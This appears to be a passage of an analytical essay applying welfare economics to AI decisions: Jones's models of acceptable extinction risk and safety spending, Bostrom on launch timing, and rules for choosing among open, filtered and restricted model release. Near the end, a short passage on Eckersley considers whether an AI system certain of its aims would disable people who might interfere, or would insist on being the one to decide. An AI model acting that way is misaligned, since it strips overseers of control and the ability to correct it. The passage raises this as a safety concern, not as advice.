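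The poorer person's willingness to gamble also depends on whether he shares in the growth. At a yearly risk of 2% and a v of 2.5, his own consumption has to grow by more than 5% a year to make the risk worthwhile. Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, expects that markets left alone would give most of the gains from AI to whoever owns the scarce inputs. He considers how to share those gains an ethical question, on which his economics doctorate gives him no special authority. The answer still affects the case for taking the risk, because in the model a policy that gave poorer people less of the growth would also give them less reason to accept the danger.

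The formula gives implausible results for people who are poorer still. The utility of death can be set at zero or any other number, because only the gap between it and the utility of each person's life matters. Jones measured that gap only for the average American. With a γ of 2, v is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this means they would be better off dead, but very few of the many people who live on less than that would agree.

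It is even uncertain whether richer or poorer people would be more cautious. With a γ of 2, a person on half the average consumption values a year of life at about a fifth of the average figure in dollars. The wage studies that Viscusi reviewed suggest about two thirds. If so, a year of life would be worth 7.9 times the poorer person's consumption, but only 4.5 times the consumption of someone on twice the average. At a yearly risk of 2%, the richer person would now want to continue and the poorer one would want to stop. The claim that caution about AI is a luxury for the rich therefore depends on an assumption about γ that the wage evidence contradicts.

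### How much to spend on safety

People can also pay to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much Americans should spend to reduce the danger. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

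In his model, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and some risk remains no matter how much people spend.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
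| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones sets γ at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. In ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of them.

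In the remaining third, it was nearly always best to spend nothing. This happens when the danger is very small or when money does little to reduce it. For example, it would be best to spend nothing if the initial risk were 0.1%, or if the risk stayed at the baseline but spending were a fifth as effective. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not give the exact amount to spend, but it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

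However, the baseline result is hard to reconcile with the paper's own inputs. Average consumption is $56,000, so giving up 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person about $88,000. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The model seems to count only one year's worth of the ten years of spending. If so, 15.8% would be the right amount for a risk of 10%, not 1%, and the simulated averages are too high as well. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, it would be best to spend nothing unless the risk was above about 2.4%. Many AI researchers think the risk is well above that, so heavy spending may still be justified, but only with a higher estimate of the risk than Jones used.

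The model also has only one representative American, who is about 40 and has average consumption. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half as much would give up less than half as large a share of their consumption to remove the same risk. A tax that took the same share from everyone could therefore suit the average person but overcharge the poor. An 80-year-old might not expect to live until the danger arrives, so she would gain little personally by paying. The model also leaves out people in other countries, who make up most of those American spending might save.

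Wolfers recommended Jones's work to a wide audience in September 2026. He disclosed that Jones is a friend who is on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, which has a large stake in how fast AI develops. Jones wrote both papers before he joined Anthropic.

### Old and young

Age matters more if AI could greatly extend people's lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive. On average they have about 40 years left. If a superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it would raise their life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone, x, satisfied

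(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

This first calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research lowers the risk, though about 170,000 people die every day. In many of his cases, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it fully, because researchers can learn most about its safety by studying the real system. Waiting becomes more attractive if people value their next decade more than a decade centuries away. If the initial risk is extreme and research hardly reduces it, the best plan is never to launch.

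Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. Someone with 10 years left has little to lose from an early launch and may not survive a delay, while someone with 60 years left can afford to wait for a safer system. The size of the conflict depends on how much life AI could add. If it added 20 years, the older person would gain from an immediate launch at any risk below 67%, but the younger one would gain only at a risk below 25%. If it gave both of them 1,400 years, those limits would rise to 99% and 96%.

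He argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, since old, sick and poor people have the least to lose. That depends on judging who is worse off by how people would fare without AI. Adler's prioritarian rule instead ranks outcomes by how everyone ends up, and it can favour a later launch. Suppose welfare is the number of years a person lives, and two people aged 20 and 80 would otherwise die at 80 and 90. A successful launch gives each of them 1,400 more years, and a failed one kills both. Adding up years justifies a launch at any risk of failure below 97.5%. Under strong priority for the worse off, the limit is about 36%, because the 20-year-old killed by a failed launch has the shortest life in any of these outcomes.

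Someone could also hold that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. That would strengthen the case for waiting, since the young would have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age seems unattractive mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's lives for a chance to extend their own.

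Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people would reject Bostrom's gamble even at a far lower risk. Bostrom's calculation includes years of life and their quality, but people also care about what happens after they die. Haggstrom would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built a superintelligence, but not everyone's consent, because that would amount to a ban. A majority vote would respect people's preferences better than a calculation of life expectancy, but it would still let older voters impose a risk on younger ones, or the reverse. Children would presumably have no vote.

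### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. In Jones's second model, giving more weight to the future makes it less attractive to risk extinction for infinite consumption. With a γ of 2, lowering the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The total discount rate is then 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without it, so a steady yearly benefit is worth eleven times as much with AI.

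Part of this effect comes from assuming that the birth rate stays the same while deaths fall, which makes the population grow faster permanently. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births is fixed and AI doubles everyone's lifespan, so a utilitarian who counts all future people equally should accept a risk of up to 50%. Concern for future generations therefore favours caution only if their lives would be nearly as good without AI.

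When AI is coming anyway and the question is how much to spend on safety, concern for the future simply raises the best amount. In Jones's model, a modest concern that triples the value of avoiding extinction raises it from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* infers a weaker form of altruism from what countries already spend on foreign aid, and even that roughly doubles the spending in Jones's model.

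A high risk can nevertheless weaken the case for reducing it. *High risk, low reward* argues that pessimism about humanity's survival greatly lowers the value of preventing extinction. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds only about 5 years to humanity's expected future, because something else would probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. If the risk is 1% in every century, the same cut adds about 100 years. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that people who recognise a risk of extinction become more impatient, which gives them less reason to invest in preventing it. These arguments are weaker if AI is a danger that humanity has to survive only once, as Jones assumes.

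### Guessed probabilities

Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from past cases. A 2024 survey asked 1,580 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half said at least 10%. But Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

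That range is too wide for Jones's first model to give a clear answer. Spread over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year and a 25% risk is nearly 3%, on either side of the 1.7% at which AI should stop immediately. With a γ of 1, the 10% estimate would therefore justify 40 years of rapid growth, while the 25% estimate would justify none. A higher γ makes the choice less sensitive to the risk estimate, because the gains from a few years of growth are small anyway.

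*Why They Disagree* (2025) records the argument that assigning a probability to AI doom is invalid because predictions of it rely on unknown mechanisms. But anyone deciding whether to release a powerful model still has to act as if the risk either is or isn't high enough to matter, and that judgement is harder to challenge if they refuse to give a figure.

Lashkari raises the different problem of a catastrophe that might not kill anyone. AI could instead put most people out of work or concentrate power among very few people. The value of a statistical life does not measure either harm, and people would disagree about how bad the outcome was, since those who held the power might consider it a gain.

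## Choosing a policy when the comparisons are in doubt

A developer that can't settle on one exchange rate between groups' welfare can usually still rule some rates out. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) proposed using a range of exchange rates and keeping only the rankings that hold for every rate in the range. He called this partial comparability, and complained that earlier writers had considered only the extremes of full comparability and none.

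In the running example, filtered release had the highest total when each group's scale ran from 0 to 1. Now suppose a patient's scale is e times as large as a user's, and a vetted organisation's is v times as large. The totals become:

- open release: 1 + 0.4v
- filtered release: 0.8 + e
- restricted access: 0.7e + v

Suppose the developer's staff agree only that e is between 1 and 4 and that v is between 2/3 and 1.5. Open release then ranks last at every rate in those ranges, so they can reject it without settling their dispute. They still can't rank the other two policies, because restricted access ranks first when e is 1 and v is 1.5, but filtered release ranks first when both are 1. If they later learned that e was at least 2.4, filtered release would rank first at every remaining rate.

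Pivato (2009) argues in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that crude comparisons like these are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions.

He also gives two readings of the comparisons that remain unsettled. There may be a true answer that nobody knows, in which case the staff should look for more evidence about e and v. Or there may be no answer, in which case no evidence could settle the comparisons and the staff will have to choose on other grounds.

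*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (Pivato, 2011) extends the method to gains and losses. If the developer can pair each person who loses from a filter with a different person who clearly gains more, the filter raises total welfare on every admissible scale, and the developer doesn't need to put numbers on the gains and losses. But if a filter annoys 100 million users and saves 50 lives, only 50 of those users can be paired this way, and the developer still has to decide how many annoyances a life is worth.

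### Which margins are thin

The table shows how far one group's scale can move, with the other two held at 1, before filtered release loses its lead.

| Group whose scale changes | Filtered release wins if the multiplier is | What wins just outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Between 0.875 and 3 | Restricted access below, open release above |
| People exposed to attacks | Above 0.67 | Restricted access |
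| Vetted organisations | Below 1.1 | Restricted access |

The lead over open release is comfortable, since users' stakes would have to triple to reverse it. The lead over restricted access is thin, and disappears if the vetted organisations have just over 10% more at stake than the developer assumed, or if users have an eighth less. Restricted access would also come out ahead if the vetted organisations' stakes were 6% higher than assumed and users' stakes were 6% lower.

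More research comparing filtered release with open release would therefore probably be wasted. The developer should first count the people in each group, because doubling a group's size has the same effect on the totals as doubling its scale. It could then check two scores that strongly affect the result. If exposed people valued restricted access at more than 0.8, instead of 0.7, restricted access would overtake filtered release. If the filter could let through a little more of the vetted organisations' ordinary work, their score for filtered release would rise above 0 and the margin would widen. Neither check requires comparing one person's welfare with another's.

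### Minimising the largest regret

If the evidence doesn't settle which option is best, the developer still needs a rule for choosing. One candidate is to pick the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the welfare an option produces and the most that any option could have produced in the same circumstances. Manski (2024), in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, favours this rule because its choice is never far from the best one available, whatever turns out to be true.

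Suppose the developer takes three possibilities seriously: that all the scales are equal, that the vetted organisations' scale is three times as large as the others, and that the users' scale is four times as large as the others.

| Regret | Equal scales | Vetted organisations × 3 | Users × 4 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Filtered release | 0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
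| Restricted access | 0.1 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Open release wins, although it has the lowest total when the scales are equal. But the table holds a patient's unit fixed across the three columns. If the developer fixes a user's unit instead, "users × 4" becomes "everyone else × ¼", and the regrets in that column shrink to 0, 0.05 and 0.675. Restricted access now has the smallest maximum regret, 0.675. The exchange rates are the same in both versions, so the winner depends on whose unit is held fixed. This problem doesn't arise when the developer has settled how to measure welfare and is unsure only about facts, such as how many attacks a filter will stop.

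The statistician Herman Chernoff raised a different objection in 1954, that removing an option can change how the rule ranks the others. In the table, open release ranks ahead of filtered release, but the two tie at 0.4 if the developer drops restricted access. Manski replies that this kind of consistency has no value in itself, and that critics would have to show that violating it makes people worse off.

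The rule often recommends a mixture of policies. Suppose a filter could be anywhere from 3 units better per customer than no filter to 1 unit worse. Filtering everyone risks a regret of 1 and filtering nobody risks 3, but filtering three quarters of customers at random risks only 0.75. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, points out that such a lottery treats people equally beforehand and unequally afterwards, which democracies usually avoid, though they accept it in tax audits and medical trials. A more serious problem for a misuse filter is that an attacker needs only one unfiltered account, so the unfiltered quarter could let in nearly all the harm.

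### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

The Nash bargaining product multiplies the groups' gains, each measured from a fallback point, which is what would happen if the groups failed to agree. Tripling one group's utility scale triples the product for every option and doesn't change their ranking, so the rule seems to avoid comparing people's utility.

The comparison returns through the fallback. Suppose that without an agreement the model would leak to criminals and nobody else could use it, and that each group would find this half a unit worse than its worst option. Filtered release then has the highest product:

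- open release: 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.675
- filtered release: 1.3 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.975
- restricted access: 0.5 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 0.9

If the vetted organisations could buy a similar model elsewhere, failure would leave them only 0.1 below their worst option. The products would then be 0.375, 0.195 and 0.66, and restricted access would win. The organisations would get the policy they prefer because they have an alternative. Patients have no alternative, and a rule that rewards having one seems a poor way to decide how much protection patients get.

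Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the product to the sum. They asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 on a medical visit, and another saved each group $51. The first has the larger sum ($203 against $153), but the second has a much larger product.

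When the product and sum rules disagreed, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts added, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product. The charts seem to have mattered, because without them only 56 of 132 answers matched the best option even when both rules agreed on it.

The result is weaker evidence against utilitarianism than it looks. Moore and colleagues treated dollars, days and years as utility, and they note that multiplying the utilities ranks the options in the same order as adding their logarithms. A utilitarian who thinks that each extra dollar matters less would therefore give the same answers. The word "compromise" may also have led people to look for a proposal every group could accept. They might have answered differently if asked which proposal did the most good.

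The choice between the rules may not often change the decision. Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the product disagreed in about 15% of cases in one large dataset of moral dilemmas, and in about 1% or less in two others.

### Rights that no total can override

If an option would violate someone's right, it is ruled out, however much total utility it would produce. Anthropic's absolute ban on helping to create biological weapons works this way, and so does a limit on each person's losses in model training. If patients have a right not to face a serious added risk of attack, open release is ruled out, and the developer can choose between the other two options by comparing their total utility.

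But users could claim a right to tools that others have, which would rule out restricted access, and the vetted organisations could claim a right to defend their own systems, which would rule out filtered release. If all three claims hold, no policy is left. Manski complains in the February 2025 draft of *What is the General Welfare?* that philosophers often list several rights without saying which takes priority when they conflict. Ranking the rights would resolve the conflict, but it requires a judgement about whose interests matter more.

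Rights are also hard to apply to risk. Every way of releasing a model slightly raises somebody's risk, so a right against any added risk would forbid every release. A right against "serious" risk needs a threshold, and whoever sets it has to weigh the danger against what other people would lose.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators* discusses Sen's result that rights can even conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose there is one licence for an unfiltered model. Ada, who is cautious, would most like nobody to have it, but would rather hold it herself than let Ben have it. Ben would most like Ada to have it, so that she sees how useful the model is, but would rather have it himself than let it go unused.

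If Ada and Ben may each decide whether to take the licence or leave it unused, respecting Ada's choice means ranking "nobody" above "Ada", and respecting Ben's means ranking "Ben" above "nobody". But both prefer "Ada" to "Ben", so the rankings form a circle and none of the three outcomes ranks highest. The case depends on each caring what the other does, which is common with dangerous technology.

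### Asking the public

A developer could instead let the people affected decide. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a language model and vote on them. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had compared its rules for model behaviour with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world and had changed some of the rules as a result.

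Both exercises were about how a model should behave, which is an easier question than who should have access to it. A vote on the three release options could again produce a cycle, in which each option loses to another by majority. It would also give an irritated user and an endangered patient one vote each, regardless of how much each had at stake.

Discussion before the vote can help with this. Users who hear from a hospital technician may decide that a filter is worth the inconvenience, and the technician may learn which harmless requests it blocks. The organisers still have to choose whom to invite, and their choice can decide the result. A panel of 1,000 Americans has no members from Manila, while a panel of 1,000 people that represented the world's population would have only about 40 from the United States.

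### Changing the options

All these rules apply to a fixed set of three options, but a developer can often do better by designing a fourth. Suppose it gives the public a filtered model and the vetted organisations an unfiltered one, roughly as Anthropic did in June 2026. Users still score this at 0.8 and patients at 1. The vetted organisations might score it at 0.9, slightly below their score for restricted access, because their competitors now have a version too.

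The tiers total 2.7, compared with 1.8 for the best of the original options, and the ranking is much less sensitive to the scales. Restricted access would win only if the vetted organisations' multiplier were above 11, whereas 1.1 was enough before. Open release would win only if the users' multiplier were above 7.5. People who disagree widely about exchange rates could all accept the tiers.

This depends on keeping the tiers apart. If a vetted employee sold access to criminals, patients would face much the same danger as under open release. If the chance of that lowered patients' score from 1 to 0.2, plain filtered release would do better than the tiers whenever patients' multiplier was above about 1.1, so the choice would again depend on the disputed multiplier. Tiers also don't help against a risk of extinction, and they require the developer to decide who gets into the upper tier, which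 may leave out small hospitals.

Compensation can also settle a dispute without anyone having to compare the two sides' welfare, provided the winners actually pay it and the losers freely agree to the amount. For example, a developer that chose filtered release could pay security firms for the extra hours they spend working around the filter. The firms are easy to find and can document their losses.

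Victims of an attack are harder to compensate, because nobody knows beforehand who they will be and the dead can't be paid. At $12 million a life, compensation for a release that killed 10,000 people would total $120 billion, which could bankrupt the developer before most families received anything. Agreement is also a weaker safeguard when the people made worse off are poor, since someone who needs rent money may accept a small payment for a large risk.

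A third approach is to start with steps that the developer can undo. The developer can widen access to a model that runs on its own computers and narrow it again if attacks increase, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Suppose it restricts access for the first tenth of the model's useful life. If the scales turn out to be equal, the delay loses 0.01 units compared with filtered release from the start. If users' scale is four times as large as the other scales, the delay loses 0.27 units compared with open release.

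Those are small sacrifices to avoid a bad mistake, but only if the developer learns something while it waits. A trial period can show how often people misuse the model, but not how much a patient's fear matters compared with a user's convenience, and a trial that goes wrong may do irreversible harm. Waiting can also do harm, for example if attackers reach a hospital before it has the tools to find its weak points.

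### Choosing a formula to suit the answer

So many rules are defensible that an analyst can nearly always find one that supports the policy she already wanted. In the running example, giving each group's scale the same range selects filtered release, giving it the same sum selects restricted access, and minimising regret with a patient's unit fixed selects open release. Each of these calculations would look equally scientific if a report showed it alone.

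Manski (2011), in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, called this conflating science and advocacy and listed it among several bad habits of policy analysts. In the February 2025 draft, Manski warned that economists, too, sometimes deliberately pick a social welfare function because it justifies a conclusion they favour. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, blames incentives, arguing that scientists reward strong and novel findings and the public rewards simple analyses that end in a clear recommendation.

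Climate policy shows how much can depend on one such choice. Nicholas Stern gave future losses nearly the same weight as present ones and concluded that governments should cut emissions fast. William Nordhaus discounted the future more heavily and concluded that they should cut them slowly. Both may have chosen their discount rates in good faith, but a reader who saw only one study would not know how much the rate mattered. Jones's estimates of acceptable AI risk depend just as heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

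The problem persists. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) criticises two American reports from 2025, one from the National Academies and one from the Department of Energy, for failing to use welfare economics to weigh the tradeoffs.

The economist Paul Samuelson thought economists could legitimately work out what various value judgements imply, whether or not they share them. An analyst can do this for a release decision by reporting the result under several rules and saying where it changes. It would also help if the developer chose its main rule before seeing the totals. Manski's preferred rule, minimising regret, also needs to be compared with others, because he defends it partly by introspection and, as the example shows, it can favour any yardstick the analyst likes.

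### Building the doubt into AI systems

AI systems that make such choices themselves usually have a single objective that ranks every outcome. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that this is a mistake when the stakes are high. He starts from population ethics, where principles that each seem hard to reject can together rank outcomes in a circle, so any complete ranking has to break at least one of them. Learning the objective from people's choices doesn't help if it still gives each outcome a single score, as a standard reward model does.

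He proposes instead that a system could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or hold probabilities over different rankings, and he proves how much doubt each approach requires. The majority votes in the running example can illustrate this. Suppose a system should respect all three majorities: open release over filtered release, filtered release over restricted access, and restricted access over open release. Leaving only the last pair unranked fails because the first two majorities already imply that open release beats restricted access, so the system has to leave at least two pairs unranked.

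If it instead assigns probabilities to complete rankings, each ranking contradicts at least one of the three majorities. Its probabilities of contradicting each majority therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is a third or more. For a circle of n principles, at least one is 1/n or more.

Eckersley conjectures that doubt would also make powerful systems safer, because an agent with uncertain aims has less reason to disable people who might interfere than an agent that is certain what is best. This isn't obviously true, since a system could be unsure how to weigh patients against users and still be sure that it should be the one to decide.

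He concedes that the hardest problem is deciding how an uncertain system should act. It could do nothing, ask a person, pick at random, look for a better option or treat the unranked options as equally good. Under one of his rules, the system takes the action most likely to be best if its lead is large enough, and otherwise asks for supervision. This rule suits a model advising a hospital on which security flaw to repair first. It suits a misuse filter less well, because a filter handles too many requests for people to review every close case, and anyone who does review one still has to make the comparison that the system didn't make.

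Economists who tried to avoid comparing people's welfare ran into the same difficulty. In a 1953 reply to them, cited in Manski's February 2025 draft, Clifford Hildreth argued that anyone who wants to say more than the Pareto principle allows cannot avoid every comparison and has to decide which to make. Refusing to decide still leaves some policy in force, with its own winners and losers.

Suppose a developer has already given vetted organisations access, says it can't compare this with filtered release, and keeps the policy it has. If patients and users have equal scales, that policy maximises total welfare only if the vetted organisations have at least 1.1 times as much at stake as either group. The developer may not believe this, or may have no opinion, but the users still go without the model.
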